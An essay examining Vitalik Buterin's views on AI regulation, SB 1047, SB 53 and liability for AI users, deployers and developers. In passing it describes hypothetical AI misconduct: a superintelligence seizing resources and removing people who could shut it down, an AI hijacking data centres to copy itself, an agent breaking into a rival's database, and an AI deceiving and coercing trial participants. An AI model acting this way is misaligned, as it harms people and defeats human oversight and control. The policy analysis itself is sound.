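# Vitalik Buterin on AI regulation, liability and who should bear responsibility

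## Who Buterin is and what he said about AI rules before 2025

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who at 19 created Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the world's second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so that no single company or state has to run it. In recent years Buterin has also written about artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks AI could kill everyone, but also that most plans to prevent this would give some government, army or company far too much power. In January 2025, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) set out the rules he would accept. The first was legal liability, placed close to the people who use AI. If liability proved too weak, he would accept a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

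Two parts of his background help to explain the distrust. One is Ethereum, whose community deliberately works to stop any one group from dominating the network. A single program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the network, but that share later fell below 45%. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) attributed the drop to coordinated effort rather than the market. The other is his Russian origin. In a 2024 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin traced his own trust in government to a comfortable Australian childhood, and Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".

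### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which the injured party enforces by suing afterward. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A shop that ignores a wet floor for an hour has to pay a customer who slips, but probably wouldn't if it had mopped at once. Under strict liability, a defendant pays however careful it was. Courts often apply this rule to blasting, so a firm that dynamites rock pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every precaution.

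When AI causes harm, there are usually several possible defendants, and Buterin sorts them into users, deployers and developers. The user might be an accountant who asks a chatbot to draft a tax return. The deployer is the intermediary that offers the AI as a service, perhaps a software firm that includes the chatbot in its tax program. The developer is the company that built the underlying model. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, builds the models behind ChatGPT and sells access to ChatGPT.

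Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3, make responsibility harder to assign. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Someone who runs such a model on a home computer has no deployer, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Licensing and mandatory testing apply before any harm occurs. Licensing requires a company to get a regulator's permission to build or release a system, while mandatory testing requires it to run certain safety checks first, much as drug makers must run trials. Such rules can in principle prevent disasters that no payment could repair, including human extinction, after which nobody could sue. But somebody has to decide in advance which systems are dangerous, and whoever decides that also has a say over who may build them. Liability leaves that decision to the builder,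 who must pay for mistakes. The prospect of paying also gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, provided that a court could identify it and it could afford the damages. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, combined the two approaches by pairing safety tests before release with liability for careless developers.

### "My techno-optimism" and d/acc

On 27 November 2023, Buterin published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word response, by Fortune's count, to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that celebrated technology and markets almost without reservation. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars were only temporary dips, and he wrote that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. But he disagreed with Andreessen about how technology should be directed. He credited the ozone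 layer's recovery to governments signing the Montreal Protocol, and did not expect profit-seeking alone to produce such a result.

Buterin called his own programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and comes from "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants almost all technology to advance faster. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. d/acc means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Buterin acknowledged that the core idea came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that calls the idea differential technology development. His examples include air filters, rapid vaccines, cryptography and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favours notes that users with opposing politics both rate as helpful.

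Buterin sees defensive technology as partly a substitute for coercion, since a well-defended society needs fewer rules. If vaccines arrive quickly, a state has less reason to police people who spread disease, and if computers are secure, it has less reason to breach everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so, he argued, allowed it to keep an unusually loose and democratic form of government. The weak point of this theory is that it depends on separating defensive technologies from offensive ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that most technologies can serve either purpose.

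### Two fears about advanced AI

Buterin wanted unusual caution with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that thinks far better than people do. He argued that AI is a new kind of mind, not comparable to the printing press or the aeroplane, and that its rise may be more like humans overtaking the other apes. He also argued that an AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors, whereas a climate disaster, a nuclear war or an engineered plague would leave some.

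He had in mind what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats to one's own survival. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligent system could therefore take the Earth's resources and remove the humans who might switch it off. Nobody knows how to give such a system a concern for people that holds up in unfamiliar situations. Buterin called this a speculative hypothesis that had nevertheless survived a decade of scrutiny, and he cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. His own estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome was about 10% in 2023. Early in 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that it had fallen to 8 or 9%, partly because progress over the previous year had felt slower than the year before.

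Buterin's second fear was that a few people could use AI to control a whole country. Large tyrannies of the past had limits because rulers could not be everywhere or watch everyone. Modern transport weakened the first limit, and AI could remove the second. Buterin reasoned that if OpenAI could serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, then a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, might hold down a country with similar tools. Robot armies would make this worse by replacing the soldiers and officials who have sometimes refused orders. He thought a regime with these advantages might never fall. In the interview, he said that Russian police already let protests go ahead, identify the participants from camera footage, and knock on their doors days or weeks later.

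These two fears are in tension, and together they gave Buterin reasons to doubt the most familiar proposals of the time. One was a multinational consortium that alone would build the most powerful AI, which he thought would turn into a minimal world government. The opposite proposal, which he called polytheistic AI, would spread many AIs among many owners so that none could dominate. He had more sympathy for this one but doubted it would last, because a self-improving system could pull ahead of the rest and nothing would then restore the balance. Nielsen agreed with him on this point, noting that information businesses tend towards a single winner. In the long term, Buterin hoped people would gradually merge with AI, through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps more radical steps later, but that hope gives legislators little to act on.

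### The polls on delay and monopoly

To find out whether others shared his distrust, Buterin ran polls on social media asking whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. He used three platforms and, on each, named a corporation, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin conceded that each poll was small but argued that getting the same result across so many sources and options made up for it.

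Polling on three platforms makes up for less than Buterin suggested, because his followers on each are similar and share the same bias. As Nielsen pointed out, people who follow the creator of Ethereum tend to want alternatives to money issued by states, so their dislike of central control is expected. The question also forced a choice between two drastic options. Buterin used the answers to explain public resistance to licensing, but he hadn't asked his followers about a licensing scheme that approved a dozen competing companies. The polls do show that a particular audience, many of them presumably keen on technology, would rather wait ten years than trust any single owner.

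### What the essay says about rules

Very little of "My techno-optimism" deals directly with regulation. In the main passage that does, Buterin objected that proposals at the time were meant to limit AI development to a smaller number of people through licences and regulatory requirements. He wrote that even if these proposals lowered the risk of extinction, they might raise the risk of a permanent slide into centralised totalitarianism.

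As an alternative, he asked whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical AI, together with a requirement that developers open-source the models that remain legal. The open-source requirement was meant to weaken the profit motive and widen access. These rules would be severe, in some ways harsher than licensing, but they would at least treat everyone alike. Buterin did not say that he supported them.

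Elsewhere in the essay, he told libertarian readers that d/acc allowed for government intervention now, at least if cultural pressure failed, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later. He did not mention liability in the essay.

The omission matters because the essay had no other account of why a company would choose the safer product. Nielsen pressed this point within days. Safety is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it but few people pay for it, so markets supply too little. He gave the example of the Covid-19 vaccine makers, who captured almost none of the value they created, and asked how exactly the market should change. In a footnote he wondered about an "AI safety tax" in response to harms that AI causes. Such a tax resembles liability, which also puts a price on harm, except that the money would go to the state instead of the victim.

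### The 80,000 Hours interview

In an 80,000 Hours conversation early in 2024, Wiblin suggested to Buterin that many people who quarrel over AI rules are really arguing about how far to trust authority, even when the stated question is whether AI could escape human control. Those who fear a Big Brother state, he said, will oppose any plan that strengthens one. Buterin agreed, and added that this distrust isn't limited to American libertarians, because governments distrust one another in the same way. People might accept their own government as the world's AI overseer, but they would feel differently about a major government picked at random.

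His most concrete suggestion for making regulation less threatening was to exempt any AI that runs locally on realistic consumer hardware. In practice, the models small enough to run at home are the ones that offer the advantages of openness, such as keeping one's data private and knowing that the tool will not vanish or change overnight, so a rule aimed only at the largest systems would preserve those advantages. UK officials he had just met seemed receptive to regulating by scale. He expected this approach to win over some sceptics, though not the companies at the frontier. He also recognised that it would not work forever because, he said, even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence.

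Buterin also spoke well of the British government's approach at that stage, which was to build its ability to evaluate models before regulating much. He argued that governments that act too early use up public trust and have less of it when the danger is real. He acknowledged, however, that governments that wait may get no clear warning.

A global pause worried him more. He thought enforcing one would require something close to a world government, because an AI system one step short of catastrophe could be worth trillions of dollars, creating an immense temptation to cheat. Once such an authority existed, factions would fight to control it and use it for other ends, such as banning human genetic enhancement, a practice he supports. Nuclear controls had avoided this because their scope was so narrow, but he could not name an equally clear line for AI. Within a year, however, he proposed a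 more limited pause mechanism of his own.

### The problem of short timelines

The 80,000 Hours interview also covered doubts about whether defence would be enough without rules. Wiblin relayed an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai that AI will speed up every branch of technology at once, and a single branch that favours the attacker could be enough to destroy civilisation. Buterin replied that strong defences in one field can make up for weakness in another, as they often have in the history of war. That is a fair answer for older military technology such as cannons and castles, but it is less convincing for the kind of threat Nielsen had in mind when he called d/acc "not nearly sufficient", a weapon so easy to make that the only protection is for nobody to learn how.

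Buterin himself raised a harder objection, which was about time. He said his list of defensive technologies might be the most important thing in the world if powerful AI is fifty years away, but asked what use it would be if powerful AI is five years away. He answered that his own estimates ranged from five years to five hundred, so it made sense to prepare for all of them, and that with long-term projects, people at least know what they are buying time for. This is a weak answer for the five-year case, because better air filters and vaccine pipelines take years to build and do nothing to slow an AI company down. He did accept that some sectors might have to slow down over the next decade, but did not say which ones or how.

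By January 2025 Buterin had conceded more to his critics, and he described the AI safety community's objection as the most compelling criticism of his essay. In his summary, these critics expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that on this schedule governments must slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones, with rules strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had offered no specific strategy for this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

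The admission is accurate. His question about a research ban had concerned its popularity, and the exemption for consumer hardware limited regulation without specifying what regulators should do. So he asked himself what regulation he would support if the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

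## His comments on California's SB 1047, 2024 to 2025

Buterin began his answer with SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced in February 2024 and that had already failed. Buterin considered it the main AI regulation proposed that year. His comments in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote, were mostly favorable, but by January 2025 he thought the bill had a basic flaw. Both judgments depend on which models the bill covered.

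### What the final bill required

SB 1047 covered only very expensive models. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Another company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on extra data) became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Below those amounts, the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Guide to SB 1047*. But the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies was poorly drafted and, read literally, covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

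Before training, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model, and a way to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer had to explain in the plan how it would test for dangerous abilities, and publish the plan with secrets removed. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

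The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that, with little human oversight, did things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. A final clause added other harms of similar gravity. The bill did not cover a chatbot that libelled someone or repeated dangerous information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

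The bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence. If attackers used a covered model to black out a power grid and did $2 billion of damage, the developer would not be liable merely because its model was used. A court would consider how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If the developer had been careless, the Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, far less than the damages in this example. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a dangerous release before any harm occurred. Victims gained no new right to sue but kept their existing ones,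 and developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### What Buterin said in August 2024

Buterin's best-known remarks on the bill were a reply to Elon Musk, who wrote on 26 August that California "should probably pass" it. The next day, the cryptocurrency press published conflicting accounts of the exchange, mostly in paraphrase.

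One of Buterin's remarks may predate the exchange. The Japanese crypto trading platform bitbank reported in an undated brief, *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持* ("Elon Musk and Vitalik back US AI regulation bill"), that he approved of the separate category for critical harm and of how clearly the bill distinguished it from other bad effects. A few months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that he could not name a clear line that would keep AI controls narrow. The bill's threshold for critical harm, mass casualties or $500 million in damage, is at least an attempt to draw one.

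The reports conflict on what Buterin said about the bill and open-weight models. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* (2024) reported that he asked what evidence there was that the bill would target such models. CoinGape's *Elon Musk Advocates for Controversial AI Bill, Counters OpenAI & Google* (2024) reported nearly the opposite, that he said recent developments showed efforts to bring them under the bill. Coinspeaker's version is more believable because it matches what Buterin later wrote.

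A third account, The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California's AI Safety Bill* (2024), suggests how the confusion arose. It reports that he noted that earlier drafts could have restricted open-source development and that some people had supported banning open weights. He then wondered whether courts might read the duty of reasonable care in that way. A reporter working quickly could have mistaken this for an accusation. The Shib Daily is not a careful source either, since it lists Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety among the bill's critics, although the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

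All these outlets except The Shib Daily also reported his view of the bill's purpose. CoinGape quoted his "charitable read" that the medium-term goal was to mandate safety testing. bitbank added that a developer could not release a model if the tests revealed abilities that threatened the world. The bill's text largely supports his reading, because it required tests and forbade some releases. But it banned release only when the risk was unreasonable, so a company with strong safeguards could have released a model that would be dangerous without them.

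Several headlines presented these remarks as support for the bill. The Shib Daily wrote that he "champions" it, and CoinEdition's *California's Bold AI Safety Bill* described him as endorsing it. His reported words fall short of an endorsement, since he neither asked anyone to pass the bill nor weighed its benefits against its costs. Musk, by contrast, said that California should probably pass the bill. The AI company Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* records that even then its co-founder Jack Clark wrote, "This isn't an endorsement".

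In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed their supporters and then added that Buterin had "praised" the bill. That is a more accurate word for what Buterin did, though the choice proves little by itself because they also used it for Musk, who had gone further.

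### The open-source objection

Opponents' most serious argument was that developers would be held responsible for copies of their models that they could not control. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* applied this argument to Meta, which had just released Llama 3.1, by far the most powerful open-weight model yet. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and Meta cannot stop them. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI about an earlier draft of the bill, made the same complaint on behalf of all developers of large models.

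The argument is strongest when applied to the duty of reasonable care. If cheap retraining can undo any safeguard, a court might decide that the only careful choice is to keep a powerful model's weights private. The bill would then have stopped the open release of the most powerful models without explicitly prohibiting it. Start-ups and academics would have lost access to those models, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

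Buterin disagreed with the charge in January 2025, replying that the bill's cost thresholds limited it to the most powerful models. He wrote that even Llama 3 was probably below the thresholds. This was a good answer for the open models of 2024, but it is weaker for later ones, because training budgets were growing and Meta was likely to pass $100 million soon. A start-up that depends on free models also gains little from its own exemption if the best models stay private.

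In a fuller defence of the bill, thezvi pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. A developer would not be liable just because someone misused its model. Its own lack of care had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and careless companies already faced such claims under existing negligence law. He thought that if Meta could not release a model without carelessly enabling a catastrophe, it should not release the model. He thus conceded that the bill might have blocked some open releases, but argued that blocking them would have been right. Buterin's reply avoids this choice as long as open models stay cheap enough.

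### "Overfitted to the present-day situation"

Looking back in January 2025, Buterin saw a larger problem, which he thought the bill shared with most regulation. He called it "overfitted". The term comes from statistics, where an overfitted model matches its existing data so closely that it fails on new data. An overfitted rule fits today's technology in the same way and stops working when the technology changes. (He had another objection, about military exemptions, that applied to AI regulation generally.)

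His first example was V3, a state-of-the-art model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released after a training run that cost only $6 million. His second was that spending was moving from training, which was all SB 1047 measured, to inference, the computation a model uses each time it runs. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 use more inference because they work through a problem at length before answering.

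The $6 million covers only the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. In its technical report, the company multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out salaries and earlier research and experiments. Those omissions matter for judging whether a small start-up could do the same, but Buterin's comparison of $6 million with $100 million is still fair, because SB 1047 also counted only the computation used for training.

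V3 was also far below the other threshold. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26, so V3 would have escaped the bill on both counts.

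V3 alone is weak evidence that the bill would have failed, because the bill was meant to catch models that might bring new catastrophic abilities, and V3 roughly matched models that American companies had already released. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written when legislators added the $100 million minimum, thezvi expected this pattern. He thought that by the time $100 million bought a given level of ability, someone else would already have trained a bigger model, which the law would have covered. The falling cost of a given ability is stronger evidence. If it keeps falling, a model that really can help to build a weapon will eventually cost less than $100 million. Tests on an earlier, larger model might have given warning by then, but they would place no duty on whoever built the cheaper one.

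As thezvi noted, the state could in effect have updated the thresholds to exempt more models but never to cover more. A model had to meet both a computing threshold and a dollar threshold to be covered. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts were fixed in law and could change only with inflation. If the agency had responded to V3 by cutting the main computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^24, V3 would have met it, but its cost would still have been $94 million below the dollar threshold.

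An earlier draft handled this better because it also covered any model about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little it cost. The rule would therefore have reached more models as training became cheaper. Legislators removed that clause in the same amendments that added the $100 million minimum. The change reassured people who feared the bill would reach small developers, but it also made it easier for capable models to fall outside the bill as training costs fell.

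Buterin's two judgments are therefore in tension. He dismissed the threat to open source because the cost thresholds were high, then criticised the bill for relying on those thresholds. V3 is itself an open-weight model, so a rule flexible enough to cover its successors would again raise the concern about open source that he had dismissed. He did not discuss this conflict. To avoid overfitting, he preferred to rely on general liability, which needs no cost threshold.

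His point about inference is only partly right. The bill would have required developers of covered models to test for what later modifications might add, including access to new tools, so extra abilities at run time would still have been examined. But a model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the bill, no matter how powerful it became through heavy spending on inference.

Newsom had raised a similar concern three months before Buterin. In his veto message, quoted in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at large ones could give a false sense of security. But he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic tasks. Senator Scott Wiener replied, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark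 AI Bill*, that Newsom's message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

### SB 53, the law California passed instead

In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called a "weaker sequel". The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

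The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations but replaced the training-cost test with one based on a company's revenue. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million in a July draft that a California State Assembly committee analysed. A company with that much revenue can no longer avoid these duties by training a model cheaply if the training uses enough computation. A model like V3 would again fall outside the law, because V3 used only a thirtieth of the threshold. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

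SB 53 creates no liability for harm. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish its plan, report an incident or follow its own rules, whether or not anyone was hurt. Someone injured by a careless developer still has to rely on ordinary negligence law. The law keeps a training threshold of the kind Buterin had called overfitted and leaves out SB 1047's liability provisions, but he has made no known public comment on SB 53.

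## The January 2025 case for liability on users, deployers and developers

Buterin turned to liability instead of repairing SB 1047's thresholds, as he considered liability general enough to avoid overfitting. If a cheap model does damage next year that only an expensive one could do today, the victim has the same claim. He acknowledged that lawsuits would not restrain militaries.

He added that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for the same reason. Robin Hanson, an economist who is less worried than some about a sudden AI catastrophe, argued for it in *Foom Liability* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger were large and do little harm if it were small.

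In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) makes a further argument for liability by contrasting AI with climate change. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the harm from each ton, though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to estimate the harm from a laboratory's decisions in advance, but easier to trace an accident to the system that caused it. A jury also rules after a system has failed, so it knows more than a regulator could have known beforehand.

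Buterin left one important choice open, because he did not say whether he wanted negligence or strict liability.

### Users first

Buterin considered users the most natural people to hold liable because they decide how an AI is used, while the link between a model's design and its eventual use is often unclear. For example, a person who asks about toxic chemicals knows whether they want to teach a class or poison someone, but the model's developer cannot easily tell.

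He also thought that user liability would push the industry toward the right kind of AI, which he described as "mecha suits for the human mind". A mecha suit is a science-fiction robot that a person wears and steers. Customers who must pay for an AI's mistakes have a reason to prefer one that keeps checking what they want. Buterin argued that such a tool would cause a catastrophe only if its user wanted one, whereas a self-sustaining artificial mind might go rogue. (He later proposed a one-minute limit on autonomy.)

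His other reason for favoring user liability was that placing liability further from the user has bad side effects. A deployer that had to pay for its customers' misdeeds would want to check their identities, monitor their requests and turn away anyone who looked risky. Buterin feared that companies would also keep their models closed, lock out large regions of the world, or secretly work with governments to restrict people.

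That benefit is smaller than it looks, because victims cannot sue people they cannot identify. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who never come to court from those who come but cannot pay. A court could reach anonymous users only if someone had recorded their identities, which is part of the surveillance Buterin wanted to avoid.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause a different problem. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find new customers and it breaks into a rival's database. Under negligence, the owner might owe nothing, because they had no reason to expect the break-in. Under strict liability, the owner would pay, and would probably choose a safer product next time. Buterin hoped for this pressure, but it works only if buyers can tell which products are safer before something goes wrong,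 and developers know far more about that than shopkeepers do. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. At that stage there may be no customer, so the victim's obvious target is the developer.

### Users who cannot pay

Buterin discussed what he called a classic objection to making only users liable. Many users are individuals without much money, so nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens prevention as well as compensation. In his example, a person with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and do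 risky things too often.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of causing $200 million in harm. A company with $1 billion could pay for all of it, so its expected loss is $2 million. A user with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so the user's expected loss is only $500. Now suppose a safer model costs $100,000 more and cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%.

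| | Company with $1 billion | User with $50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected payment with the ordinary model | $2,000,000 | $500 |
| Expected payment with the safer model | $200,000 | $50 |
| Saving from the safer model | $1,800,000 | $450 |
| Extra price | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The company would buy the safer model and be $1.7 million better off. The user would pay at most $450 for it, even though either purchase would benefit potential victims equally.

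Buterin replied that the objection can be overstated, because some users are too small to sue but the average customer of an AI developer is not. Developers would therefore still want to offer products that protect their customers from large claims. The example supports him if the developer sells everyone the same model, because the safety the company demands then also protects people from the small user's mistakes. But the developer might sell a safer version to companies and a cheaper one to everyone else.

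Large customers also pay mainly to prevent their own accidents, such as leaked records or bad medical advice. A bank gains little from a model that refuses to help strangers make a bioweapon, and a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a terrorist. Buterin's reply therefore addresses accidents much better than deliberate attacks. He accepted that the objection was still valid and that someone with enough money needed a reason to take care.

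The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether users take precautions. Suppose the user with $50,000 could halve the original 1% risk by spending $400. Under strict liability, this would reduce the expected payment by only $250, so the user would not do it. Under negligence, if a court regarded the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the whole $500 expected payment and be worth the money. Shavell proved more generally that defendants who cannot pay in full take proper care at lower levels of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

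His result assumes that courts know what proper care is. Weil objects that nobody knows this for advanced AI, so a negligence rule would only make developers adopt established safety practices, while strict liability would give them a reason to invent better ones. The two arguments are compatible if the law applies negligence to ordinary users and strict liability to wealthy developers. Buterin's scheme would be stronger if it made that distinction.

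### Deployers, developers and the "tax" on control

Buterin added deployers and developers because they are easy to find and strongly influence how safe a model is. Shavell had recommended much the same remedy, extending liability to parties that have assets and can control what the person causing the harm does. There is also a case for holding several parties responsible at once. A reader commenting on *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI* points out that strict liability for only one party would leave the others with no reason to reduce the risk.

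As a general principle, Buterin suggested a "tax" on control. People may build things that they do not control, but if they do control what they build, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes", meaning society's. The figure is only illustrative, and he gave no way of measuring control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, correct faults and withdraw the model, so it would have to use some of that power to protect the public. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this power, so its duty would be correspondingly smaller.

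Buterin thought the gap for open-weight models was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, deployer liability would achieve little but do little harm. He made much the same argument about developer liability, adding that anyone who wanted an open model to do something forbidden would usually have to fine-tune it first, which would slow them down a bit.

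This underestimates the problem, because a tax on control rewards developers for giving up control. A company that feared its model might cause a disaster could reduce its legal exposure by publishing the weights, which it could never take back. The tax also conflicts with Buterin's worry about surveillance, since a deployer's obvious ways to protect the public include watching for dangerous users.

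Causation can also be hard to establish. If a terrorist uses a modified open model to make a weapon, a court has to separate the original developer's contribution from that of whoever modified the model, and from what the terrorist could have learned in a library. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if the model were one of its Llama models. But he also imagines Chinese laboratories catching up by learning from the same model, which leads OpenAI to rush and release something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that, so he concludes that open release may need direct regulation. Buterin's preference for holding users liable avoids some of these disputes because the user's decision is closest to the harm, but it helps less when an AI agent made the decision.

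### Owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin also proposed making the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophic. An AI might seize a data centre to run copies of itself, or a laboratory's DNA synthesiser to make a virus. Buterin called the idea "very d/acc friendly" because it would give people all over the world a reason to secure their computers and biological equipment. The rule would also work when the AI came from an army or an unknown programmer, since the victims could still find the data centre.

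One objection is that the owner is a victim too. A hospital whose network an AI has hijacked may already have lost its records and cancelled operations, and would then face claims from strangers. This would be defensible under negligence, because a hospital would pay if it had ignored security warnings for a year but not if it had installed every update. Under strict liability it would pay in both cases. The threat of liability would then improve security only where better security was possible. Weil observes that even leading AI companies may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a state, and a hospital would have less chance against a superintelligent AI.

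Buterin chose these owners partly because he thought they were more certain to have money. That is true of those who own large data centres, but not of everyone whose equipment an AI might use. An attack could run through thousands of home computers, whose owners are as unable to pay damages as the users in the earlier example. The proposal would make more sense if it covered only industrial equipment, as Buterin's proposed hardware pause does.

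### Harms too large to pay for

Adding richer defendants means more damages can be paid, but a large enough disaster would still leave them judgment-proof. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million.

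Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI running a drug trial tricks and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury finds that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

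Hanson proposed a formula for the same purpose in Overcoming Bias:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the payment and H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M, a fixed amount, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, deliberate deception and fighting the owners for control. If M and H were both $10 million and F were 2, an accident with three warning signs would cost $160 million, and one with all eight would cost about $5.1 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said he could see such a regime helping if countries enforced it worldwide.

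Both plans need a change in the law, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss. The plans also depend on smaller accidents happening first, and an AI that behaved well until it could do irreversible damage would cause no near misses. Weil admits this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it.

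Buterin's essay has no equivalent of these plans. He conceded that liability has gaps and is only a stopgap, with the hardware pause as a fallback. He expected liability to help earlier, by getting people to adopt defences against cyberattacks, plagues and manipulation. He cited the example of Taiwan, which had been experimenting with liability for false advertising.

He also warned against putting liability everywhere, because "the little guy" should be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits. This makes it awkward for him to support compulsory insurance, the usual remedy for defendants who could not pay damages. Weil would require AI developers to buy cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Insurers would then decide who may compete, which is close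 to the licensing that Buterin distrusts.

Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) confirms that such requirements can wrongly exclude people with few assets. It also finds that insurance reduces the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. The narrower requirement recommended in *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) might suit Buterin better. It would make insurance compulsory only for certain AI applications, so most small developers would not have to buy it.

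### The European rules and the SAFE AI Act draft

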